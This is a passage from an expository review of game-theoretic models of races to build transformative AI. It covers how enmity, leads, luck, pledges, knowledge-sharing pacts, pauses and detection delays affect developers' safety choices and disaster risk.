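So far, only the winner's safety level has mattered. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which both teams test or use the technology. They give the winner's safety level a weight of γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. With a γ of 0.8, a safety level of 0.9 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, overall safety is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the disaster risk is 20 percent.

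The risk rises as γ falls, partly because the loser is usually the less careful team. In the earlier race with a lead of 0.2 and no luck, the risk would be 70 percent instead of 60 if both teams' safety levels counted equally and neither team changed its choice.

The teams also choose lower safety levels. In the original model, a team's precautions count in full if it wins, which is when it has the most to protect. Now some of their effect comes when the team loses, and they then mostly protect the rival's prize. Economists call this a public-good problem, because each team bears the full loss of speed from its precautions while part of the benefit goes to the rival. With no information, the safety level falls to 1 − e(1 − γ) times its former value. At an enmity of 0.9 and a γ of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.55. If µ is 1.44 and there is no luck, safety drops from 0.8 to 0.44, and the risk rises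 from 20 to 56 percent.

For comparison, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the economist Todd Sandler's observation that states have cut sulphur emissions much further than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985. They say this is because a country gets more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts than of its nitrogen oxide cuts.

The value of γ for AI depends on how the technology arrives. Emery and colleagues suggest that if one developer suddenly finds an algorithm that makes its AI transformative, the others may still have fairly harmless systems, and γ could be close to 1 if they can copy a safe design. If progress is gradual, the losers will have powerful systems too, and γ will be closer to 0.5.

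Taking a weighted average may understate the danger in the gradual case. If the winner takes every precaution and the loser takes none, the risk in the model is 50 percent when γ is 0.5. But if either AI could cause a global disaster by itself, a loser with a safety level of 0 would make disaster certain. When several developers will each deploy such a system, the safety of the least careful one may matter more than the average.

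A rival that fears disaster less has a similar effect. The paper assumes that democracies fear disaster more than autocracies do, on the grounds that they tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In the model, an autocracy cuts more corners, and a democracy racing against it cuts some in response. The same would hold for any two developers that differ in how seriously they take the risk.

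### Reducing what the teams have at stake

As in the first model, lowering enmity never makes the teams less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two sources of enmity. The teams may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race is dangerous even to a team with no particular quarrel with the winner. They expect little corner-cutting in a race to build the next fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because the loser is only slightly worse off. Enmity does more harm when decisiveness is high (high m) or the loser is dangerous (low γ), and in either case the race can become extremely dangerous while enmity is still low.

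The pledge in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* is one way to lower e. Let τ be the share of the prize that the developers promise to good causes. If w is how bad a developer considers the donation, from 0 for as good as keeping the money to 1 for as bad as a disaster, the pledge lowers the effective enmity to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a w of 0.4, pledging half the prize was not enough to make the leader fully safe. A pledge of about 71 percent is just enough, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to about 0.71. In this model, the smallest pledge that makes the leader fully safe is also the leader's best pledge, as long as w is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety level without a pledge.

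Developers that don't yet know who is ahead can't match the size of their pledge to the size of the lead, so they have to pledge the whole prize to be certain of full safety. With two firms, µ at 2 and e at 0.5, pledging the whole prize benefits both if w is no more than about 0.4. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to about 0.67, so firms would gain even if the prize went to causes they like less than a rival's victory.

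The paper uses the first model, in which a partial pledge has no effect on teams that are exactly level, because they take no precautions at any enmity above zero. When luck also affects who wins, the pledge makes these teams safer too. If m is 10 and e is 0.5, level teams choose a safety level of 0.4. The half-prize pledge lowers e to 0.31 and raises their safety level to about 0.65. The proposal is therefore more promising for close races than the original analysis suggests.

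Each developer would still like its rivals to sign while it stays out. The paper's solution is a pledge that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so none can benefit from the others' promises without making its own. But a single refusal blocks the whole agreement. A leader that learns how far ahead it is may also want to renegotiate a large early pledge, even though it would still prefer that pledge to none.

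The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize and give part of it away. This is reasonable for profits but much less so for a military advantage. A pledge might therefore reduce enmity a good deal between companies in one country but very little between rival states.

### Is the race to build frontier AI decisive?

Emery and colleagues describe two possibilities. If developers can reach transformative AI by training known kinds of model on more data with more computing power, the developer with the most resources will probably get there first, especially if the decisive abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. In that case, m is high. If transformative AI instead requires an algorithm that nobody has yet found, a weaker developer could find it first, and m is low.

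According to the draft, larger training runs had been producing large and fairly predictable gains, which is some evidence for a high m. But a developer might be able to predict how much its next model will improve without knowing who will reach the final goal first. Scaling could bring several developers close to the goal, and the winner might then be whoever has the right idea for the last step.

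A more direct test would measure how often the developer ahead at the start of a period was still ahead at the end, and how this depended on the size of its lead. Size matters because tiny leads have little effect on who wins at most values of m, so m could be high even if companies a few weeks apart kept trading first place. If companies regularly lost six-month leads, that would be much stronger evidence of a low m. Even so, a model release is only one stage of the race, and luck may matter more or less in the final stage.

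The value of m also depends on how much time precautions take. Suppose a one-month lead in performance gives a 73 percent chance of winning. If dropping every precaution saves six months, m is 6, and two evenly matched teams with an enmity of 0.9 choose a safety level of 0.37. If it saves only two months, m is 2, and evenly matched teams take every precaution at any enmity. Faster safety testing would therefore lower m and make the race less decisive, even if the technology remained just as predictable.

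Developers can act only on what they believe m to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the atomic bomb project, where people took less care over safety as they grew more confident that the bomb could soon be built. They warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress in AI could have the same effect, because a developer that overestimates how much a small lead helps will cut safety for an advantage it may not get. Developers' internal forecasts and their stated reasons for skipping or shortening tests would therefore be useful evidence, even if nobody could measure m itself.

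## Races that unfold over time: what leaders and laggards do

In the models so far, each team chooses its precautions once and the race then ends. In a longer race, a laggard can keep trying to catch up, give up, or deploy a system before it is ready. Its choice depends partly on how far behind it is, and a leader that expects the laggard to deploy too early may change its own plans.

### When a laggard gives up

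Economists have studied leads in patent races, where firms pay for research and only the first to make a discovery gets the prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can drive its rivals out of the race. This depends on whether a trailing firm can leapfrog the leader.

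Suppose two firms each need ten months of research and can work only at the same fixed speed, but one started a day earlier. If both continue, the second firm pays for ten months of research and gets nothing, so it does better to quit at once. The leader can then work at whatever pace suits it.

Suppose discoveries come at random, and each firm makes one every ten months on average. The prize is worth 100, and research costs each firm 3 a month. The leader needs one more discovery and the laggard needs two. Each firm is equally likely to make the next discovery, and the laggard must make the next two to win, so it has a 25 percent chance. The race lasts 7.5 months on average, so the laggard expects to spend 22.5 for a chance worth 25, and it stays in. If it needed three discoveries, it would expect to spend about 26 for a chance worth 12.5, and it would quit.

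These firms can't gain speed by giving up safety. If the second firm in the first example could save a month by skipping tests, a one-day lead would no longer drive it out.

A laggard also has a reason to choose riskier research. Suppose the leader will finish in 12 months, and the laggard's reliable method takes 14. An unreliable method takes either 10 months or 20, with equal probability. It is slower on average, but it gives the laggard an even chance of winning instead of none. If the gamble is a dangerous AI system, its failure harms everyone, not just the laggard as in a patent race.

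### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models this danger. Two states compete to be the first to deploy a technology that would give them a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, the race goes through these steps:

1. Both states see both knowledge levels.
2. Each state decides whether to deploy the technology, and in which version. A state at level 2 can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or a less capable one that it understands better.
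3. An attempt can succeed, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. The state with the more capable version tries first, and chance decides the order if the versions are equally capable. The other state gets its turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly.
4. If nobody has won or caused a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of rising one level. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

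The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. These are the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues' model with 1 subtracted from each. If the race never ends, each state loses less than e.

An attempt is more dangerous when a state deploys a version closer to the limit of what it knows how to build. In one of the paper's examples, a state below level 3 has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster if it deploys the most capable version it can build, and a 1 percent chance if it deploys a version one level lower. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of rising a level.

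Suppose also that an attempt with the level-1 version ends the race 14 percent of the time, through either success or disaster. A laggard at level 1 then has a 3 percent chance of success and an 11 percent chance of disaster. A leader at level 2 that deploys an equally capable version has a 13 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of disaster. The laggard has a reason to try even though it is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If it waits, the leader will keep trying, and the laggard will almost certainly lose.

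Solving the model with these numbers gives the following results. The risk is the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster.

| Position | Enmity (e) | What the states do | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ahead | 0.5 | Leader deploys the cautious version, laggard waits | 7% |
| One ahead | 0.9 | Leader deploys the cautious version, laggard gambles | 41% |
| Level | 0.5 or 0.9 | Both deploy the cautious version | 7% |

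The laggard starts to gamble when e rises above about 0.79. This threshold is higher for a weaker laggard. If the level-1 version worked less often, so that the laggard's attempt had only a 1 percent chance of success, e would have to exceed about 0.94.

The paper describes three regions, which depend on e multiplied by the chance that a level-1 attempt ends the race. When this product is very low, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and the risk is zero. In the middle region, the laggard waits unless it catches up, and a race with a gap is safer than an even race. When the product is high, the laggard gambles, and the risk falls if it catches up.

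In this example, though, a gap in the middle region lowers the risk only slightly, by a few hundredths of a percentage point at an enmity of 0.5, whereas at 0.9 it raises the risk by 34 points. A government that couldn't tell which region it was in would have much more to fear from a frustrated laggard than from a level race.

A gambling laggard can also make the leader less careful. If the leader wins quickly, the laggard has no chance to cause a disaster, so for some parameter values the leader deploys its own most dangerous version. The figures above are the lowest risks that any equilibrium of the kind the paper studies can produce, so states that failed to coordinate on the safest equilibrium could face higher risks.

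The paper reports that its main results still hold under several other assumptions, including more than two states, a top level that is not perfectly safe, and disasters that harm only the state that causes them. With three states, the safest arrangement is sometimes two leaders and one laggard.

Safety research can increase the overall risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, suppose researchers reduce the danger of deploying at the limit of one's knowledge from 25 to 15 percent. At 25 percent, neither state deploys while there is a gap, and the overall risk is about 4 percent. At 15 percent, both deploy the most capable version they have at every stage, and the overall risk is about 16 percent, because the extra use outweighs the improvement in safety. This is less likely at high enmity, because the states may already be using their most dangerous versions.

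### Why level states can afford caution

Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule, s = Δ/e, two teams that know they are level take no precautions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, level states may be the careful ones. One reason is that a state can win from behind, so a leader can't rule out losing by choosing the right level of caution. This can't be the whole explanation, because Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the weaker performer win, and their teams are still most reckless when level.

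The more important difference is how a state wins. In the two earlier models, a team wins by outperforming its rival, so each small cut in safety improves its chances. In the newer model, a state wins if its own attempt works. Outperforming the rival only lets it try first, which matters little when most attempts fail. In the example above, a state level with its rival has little reason to switch to its most capable version, because switching would raise its chance of success from 13 to 14 percent but its chance of disaster from 1 to 11 percent.

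We can test this by raising the most capable version's success rate from 14 to 59 percent while keeping its chance of disaster at 11 percent. Two level states would then both use it. At an enmity of 0.95, the risk would be 16 percent when the states are level and 19 percent when there is a gap. The level race would still be slightly safer, but most of its advantage would be gone.

Whether a close AI race is dangerous therefore depends partly on what developers are competing for. Competing for customers, who can compare two AI systems and choose the better one, resembles the earlier theoretical models, while competing to build a cyberweapon that either breaks through a rival's defences or doesn't is closer to the newer one.

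### Sharing methods and revealing capabilities

People use "openness" to mean revealing either methods or test scores, which affect a race differently. A developer helps its rivals catch up if it publishes a training method or loses it to spies, but publishing only its test scores tells rivals where they stand without changing the lead. The earlier models' results on public and private information are about test scores. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the states always know each other's capability levels, so its remarks on openness are about methods.

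According to the paper, shared methods should reduce risk when they bring two hostile states level, but increase it when they turn a weak laggard into a capable one. In the example, where enmity is 0.9, a laggard whose attempts succeed 1 percent of the time waits, and the overall risk is about 8 percent. If its attempts succeed 3 percent of the time, it gambles and the risk is 41 percent. If it catches up completely, the risk is 7 percent. A leak that helps a laggard catch up only partway can therefore be worse than no leak or a complete one.

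A leader that expects its secrets to leak soon has a reason to use its advantage while it lasts, and so to take more risk now. Publishing test scores could also prompt rivals to act sooner, but it wouldn't give them any new means of doing so.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might share some of its methods in exchange for the laggard's promise not to race. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine such a pact between two states in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency.

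Each of the two states has a stock of AI knowledge and can pay for research to increase it. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser lasting harm. Ordinary discoveries are also useful, especially to a state that has them to itself. But research by either state sometimes causes an accident that harms both.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gives up its chance of being first and in return gets knowledge without paying for research. The leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first, and accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

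In the paper's main example, each state makes a discovery in 40 percent of the periods in which it does research, and one discovery in ten is transformative. Winning is worth 1 in every later period and losing costs 4. Whether the pact holds depends on the gap:

- With a gap of one discovery, the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of winning the race.
- With a gap of two, both accept.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses, because the laggard is no longer enough of a threat to be worth paying.

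Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If discoveries are worth less, a laggard far enough behind gives up with or without a deal. If they are worth too much, the leader and the laggard won't both accept the deal, whatever the gap between them.

Higher stakes can make the pact possible. If the cost of losing falls from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it would have too little to fear from a race.

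Paying the laggard to stop racing can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the laggard takes payments and stops its research, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to resume the race and the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before that point, and a leader that foresees the laggard's move will stop paying earlier still, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to resume the race. In some other cases, only payments work.

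The pact requires both states to know roughly how large the gap is. In the example, it works only when the gap is two discoveries, or about five periods of one state's research, though other parameter values allow a wider range. A leader that overestimated its lead by one discovery would turn down a deal that was in its interest. Information about capabilities is therefore useful here, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it mostly did harm. Stafford and Trager attribute that harm to the assumptions that teams know exactly what they must do to outdo each other and that doing slightly more wins the whole prize. They doubt that the first assumption holds for transformative AI, because nobody yet knows what it would take to build it.

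Their model leaves out a danger that appears in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The gap stays constant under the pact, but the laggard's technology keeps improving. If the two states are hostile enough, the laggard may reach the point where a reckless attempt has a fair chance of working. The pact would be safer if the shared knowledge were of little use for the technology the laggard has given up.

This was also a difficulty for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, Stafford and Trager's historical case. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union added that guarantee after their draft drew objections from other states, including several that US intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. But some studies have found that states receiving civilian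 help were more likely to pursue weapons. Scholars also disagree about whether the United States meant the treaty as a trade. The case shows that states will negotiate over such terms, but it is weaker evidence that sharing technology prevented proliferation.

### Would a leader pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. The model returns to a setting where each state chooses only once, but it allows a disaster to be much worse than losing the race. Each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85, which represents a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. That estimate is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

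If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P(win) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

This is Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula with σ in place of 1/m, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness (m) of 10. One of the two states always wins in the model, so σ measures how much luck affects which state reaches superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues instead describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 in performance.

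A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − e and a catastrophe costs C. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause as well when

C ≥ e(1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P(rival wins)/0.15 − 1.

Here P(rival wins) is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The state most likely to lose has the most to gain from racing, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. As the lead grows, the frontrunner becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If the rival races, a similar formula gives each state a higher threshold for pausing.

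The next table applies these formulas to states that consider a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2), with an enmity of 1 and a σ of 0.1.

| Lead (Δ) | Outcome | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 0 or 15% |
| 0.1 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | 6% |
| 0.3 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | 3% |

A small lead is the worst case. When the states are level, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. With a lead of 0.1, the laggard would race if the frontrunner paused, and the lead is too small for the frontrunner to risk that, so it doesn't pause. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner is safe enough to pause even if the laggard races. If C were only 1, level states would race too, and a lead large enough for the frontrunner to pause alone would only reduce the risk.

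Pausing is easier when enmity is lower or luck plays a larger role. In this example, a mutual pause between level states becomes stable when the cost of catastrophe reaches about 1.6. That threshold falls to about 0.8 if enmity, e, drops to 0.7 or if the role of luck, σ, doubles to 0.2.

A state that pauses in this model can still win. When both states pause, one of them, usually the frontrunner, eventually builds a safe superintelligence. Pausing here is therefore closer to careful development than to the prohibition that Roussel and colleagues discuss.

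A lead also affects what states would lose from an enforceable ban, under which nobody builds superintelligence. With C at 2 and an enmity of 1, two evenly matched states each expect a payoff of about 0.13 if both race. With a lead of 0.1, both race, and the frontrunner expects about 0.32 and the laggard −0.07. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses and expects about 0.51. The laggard expects 0.21, because its rival's pause gives it a better chance of winning and makes a catastrophe less likely. A larger lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, but also gives it more to lose from a ban. A leader's willingness to slow down while staying ahead therefore doesn't show that it would agree to a ban.

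### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous catastrophe would not slow a race once it is under way. In the model, two equally placed players each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other. Deployment is safe with probability π, which rises as time passes and safety research continues. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AGI is safe, gets its value V. The follower gets only the share of the prize that the rules give it, if any. In a catastrophe, both lose D.

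Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 500 and π is 0.8. A player that deploys first expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. If its rival deploys first, it expects −100. It therefore prefers to deploy, even though both players would be better off if nobody did. If D doubles to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −130 and −200, but the advantage of going first is still 70, because a catastrophe does the same harm whoever deploys.

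Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss. In this example, it runs from 12.5, where going first becomes the better choice, to 137.5, where deployment becomes worth the risk. A larger D raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged, so the region grows.

The algebra is right, but it only compares deploying now with the rival deploying now. The rival may wait too, and then both learn more about safety. For example, suppose player A can deploy today at a π of 0.8. If A waits, B deploys immediately with probability q, also at 0.8. Otherwise a year passes, π rises to 0.9, and each has an even chance of deploying first.

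If D, the size of the catastrophe, is 500, waiting gives A an expected payoff of −100 if B deploys at once and −10 if the year passes without B deploying. Deploying today gives A −30, so A waits if q, the probability that B deploys at once, is below about 22 percent. That threshold rises to 50 percent when D is 1,000 and 87 percent when D is 5,000. The size of the catastrophe has no effect on A's choice only when A is certain that B will deploy at once.

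Tan defends that assumption, treating the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that has already begun. Whether it holds depends on the rival's conduct and intentions. A developer that could verify that its rival was holding back would have a lower q, and the fear of catastrophe would affect its choice. Tan predicts that "warning shots", or smaller disasters that alert people to the danger, won't slow the race by themselves. But if one made both developers more afraid of a catastrophe, and each knew this about the other, q could also fall and both might wait.

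The catastrophe also stays in the calculation when the players' safety differs. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the advantage of going first becomes

π(own) × V − I + D(π(own) − π(rival)).

Tan emphasises the case in which each player thinks itself the safer one. A larger D then makes both more eager to deploy, because each believes it is protecting the world from the other. A larger D has the opposite effect on a laggard that knows it is less safe. If its own π is 0.7 and its rival's is 0.8, going first is worth 10 to it when D is 500 and −40 when D is 1,000, so it would let the safer developer win if D were large enough. When both developers think they are the safer one, credible evidence about whose system is safer could therefore restrain the one that is mistaken.

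If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leading developer could use its lead for safety work. Tan expects this to calm the early part of a race but warns of a sprint near the end, when a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may launch an unsafe system first. This part of the argument is informal, because neither player in the equations is ever ahead. Tan does agree with *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard becomes dangerous when it can deploy something and expects to lose if it waits.

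### Who takes the risk

The table sets these models beside the two earlier ones, in the cases where teams know each other's capabilities.

| Model | Who takes the risk | Does a larger lead lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader, which wins with incomplete precautions | Yes, until Δ reaches e |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Both, but the laggard is less careful | Usually |
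| Fudenberg and colleagues | Neither, since research can't cause a disaster | Not applicable, but a small lead can end the race if the laggard can't leapfrog |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Mainly the laggard if enmity is high and its technology works fairly well, otherwise mainly the leader | At high enmity, only if the laggard becomes too weak to gamble |
| Stafford and Trager | Both in a race, the leader alone under the pact | Sometimes, but too large a lead can rule out the pact |
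| Roussel and colleagues | Both at small leads, the laggard at larger ones | Yes, once the leader will pause alone, but a small lead can prevent a mutual pause |
| Tan | Whichever player deploys first | The equations have no lead, but a verified one may allow more safety work until the laggard can deploy |

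## Hidden progress and late discovery: models of monitoring

In Tan's model, players hold back if each thinks the other will probably do the same. Knowing a rival's capability mostly raised the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but knowing how a rival is behaving can lower the risk if firms can keep responding to each other. A firm that slows down may then lead its rival to slow down too, but only if the rival notices in time.

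### Stopping in full view

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance a technology at the same fixed speed. Each firm chooses only when to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and its hazard rate, λ, depends on the technology level of the more advanced firm. The disaster occurs when development crosses an unknown threshold, so the hazard is zero once both firms have stopped, and they can safely keep using what they have built.

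Suppose that the two firms are level and one considers going a little further while the other stands still. Its profits would grow at some percentage rate, but it would risk losing all of them at the rate λ. The point at which the hazard first matches or exceeds that growth is τR. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond τR in any equilibrium:

1. If one firm has stopped at τR, the other would lose more from the hazard than it would gain by going on, so it stops too.
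2. If both are still active at τR, each knows that the other will follow as soon as it stops. Stopping therefore secures a safe future in which they are level.
3. Going on is worse than this even against a rival that stands still, and worse again against one that keeps advancing.

The firms need no agreement for this, and the argument also works for more than two firms. But rivalry can still increase the danger. In one of the paper's examples, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 as a firm's technology advances, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises over time. The firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if they always share the market equally, but they may go on until it reaches 0.8 if the more advanced firm takes a larger share.

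### When news of a stop travels slowly

The paper then assumes that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If ω is the rate at which such news arrives, the average delay is 1/ω. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses customers to its rival, which is still advancing and may still cause a disaster.

In the paper's main example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The hazard is 1 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. The hazard exceeds 0.5 from the start, so both firms would like to stop at once if they could do it together. As multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time, the possible outcomes are worth:

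- 10 if both stop now
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 if the firm stops and its rival never finds out.

A firm that stops first can expect a payoff between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly the news arrives. Stopping first is better than racing when ω is above 1/15, or an average delay of less than 15 time units. If the delay is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although both would be more than eight times better off if both stopped.

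Fifteen units is a long delay, because a race at a hazard of 1 ends in disaster after one unit on average. A rival that slow has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing the stop before a disaster. That small chance is enough because a safe future is worth much more than a race. Firms need faster detection if they are more impatient or gain more from their own progress, and can tolerate slower detection if the technology is more dangerous.

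If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would like the other to stop first. A firm that outlasts its rival earns extra profit during the detection delay, and this gain shrinks in proportion to the delay. Both firms lose at a steady rate while both continue, so neither has reason to hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot beyond τR is at most of order 1/ω, so when detection is very fast, halving the delay roughly halves the upper bound on the overshoot.

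However, the limit is loose. With the numbers above, the formula gives a limit only when the average delay is below about 0.05 time units. At a delay of 0.01, it allows an expected overshoot of 0.18.

### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a "crazy" type that races whatever happens, so each firm's trust in its rival's rationality now matters. If the average detection delay in the example is two time units, there are three zones:

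- **Low trust, below about 9 percent:** no firm ever stops, in any equilibrium.
- **Medium trust, from about 9 to 17 percent:** rational firms may all stop at once, or may all race forever.
- **High trust, above about 17 percent:** racing forever becomes unlikely between two rational firms. At a trust of 50 percent, its probability is at most about 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because joint safety is worth so much in this example, which is also why a 15-unit delay was tolerable. The numbers are illustrative, and joint safety would require more trust if it were worth less.

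As detection gets faster, outcomes can get worse before they get better, because firms can stop racing in two ways. They can stop together at a date both expect, or one can stop first and let the other follow. When firms plan to stop together, each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection strengthens this temptation, since the proof arrives sooner and a firm loses less by waiting for it. But it also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

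The next table shows both effects when trust is about 8 percent. If the rival turns out to be crazy, a firm that stopped is worse off by 0.44 than one that kept racing. The chance of such a rival is 92 percent, so the expected loss from this risk is 0.40. Firms can stop together only if waiting for proof would lose them at least that much, and a firm will stop first only if it gains at least that much from a rational rival's response.

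| Average delay | Expected loss from waiting for proof | Expected gain from stopping first | What rational firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.08 | Stop together or race forever |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Race forever |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | One may stop first and the other follow |

At this level of trust, early stopping disappears when the delay falls below about 2.3 time units and becomes possible again below about 0.56. But at a delay of 0.5, the paper's formula still allows a 90 percent chance that two rational firms race forever in the worst equilibrium, and instant detection lowers this only to about 30 percent. If trust is below about 5 percent, detection does not help at any speed.

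In this example, faster detection eliminates early stopping only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent, so it doesn't show that half-measures in monitoring are dangerous in general. Above that range, firms go straight from the medium zone to the high one as detection improves. More generally, a firm needs some reason to think its rival would respond, and monitoring can't supply that reason if the firm is nearly sure that the rival will race regardless.

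### A race that firms can slow down

A permanent stop is an extreme choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can instead choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. The capability frontier is the more advanced firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any moment while the frontier is above the threshold, but not otherwise. If the firms pause while the frontier is above the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up.

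The effect of a higher hazard depends on this last assumption. In a closing discussion in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that persists after firms stop and nothing reduces. Stopping would then spare a firm only the added danger of going further. A severe hazard wouldn't stop the race if it had stopped rising, and a higher hazard at every level of technology would prolong the race, because the firms would have less left to lose. In the newer model, safety work eventually removes the danger, so a higher hazard gives firms more reason to hold back.

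If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability B, its profit at that moment is

exp(αA − βB),

where α is the effect of its own progress and β the smaller effect of its rival's. With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard λ above the threshold, two level firms that start on the threshold each expect

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, moving at speed g along with the threshold
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

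Racing is worth more than permanent pacing when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β). Permanent pacing then can't be an equilibrium, whatever the firms threaten, because either firm could race and guarantee itself at least the racing payoff.

When λ is above this cutoff, both firms prefer pacing, but each must still consider what its rival will do. If the rival always races, a firm that slows down loses the full benefit of its own progress, α, and gets no reduction in β to compensate. Racing therefore remains the best reply to racing until λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

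With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs for the hazard are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, they may all pace or all race, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 1, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. If the hazard rises with the frontier's distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

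Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits. Firms that also cared about harm to others would pace more readily. But what is best for the firms need not be safe. For some parameter values with a fairly high return on a firm's own progress, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing.

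### What a leader does with its lead

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. Meanwhile, a leader on the safety threshold moves at the threshold's speed, and a leader above it pauses. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both pace.

The paper gives an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead. If the leader paces, the laggard needs 0.2 time units to catch up. What the leader gains depends on what happens next:

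| Leader's choice | What follows | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | Both race | 0.3448 |
| Pace until level | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Pace until level | Both pace | 0.3699 |

The first two payoffs come from the paper, and the third follows from its formulas. If the leader slows down temporarily against a rival that will keep racing, it loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. The same slowdown is worthwhile if the rival will join in. The leader therefore most needs to know how the rival will behave after it has caught up.

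With a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader in this example paces only if it is less than about 0.29 ahead. A leader further ahead races, because it would have to wait too long for joint pacing to begin. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a larger lead makes the leader more careful. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finishing line, and the leader must give up its lead to get out of danger.

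Whether firms pause also depends on how far safety work has fallen behind. In the same example, two firms that are level pause if the frontier is no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. If it is further above, they race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would expose them to the danger for too long. If the hazard rises gradually with distance above the threshold, a leader slightly above it may also race a little further before pausing.

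An inspector would therefore need to know both a firm's speed and roughly who is ahead to judge whether the firm was cooperating. The pacing equilibrium requires a laggard to go at full speed, but a firm at the frontier that does so is not cooperating.

### How long can a firm hide a model?

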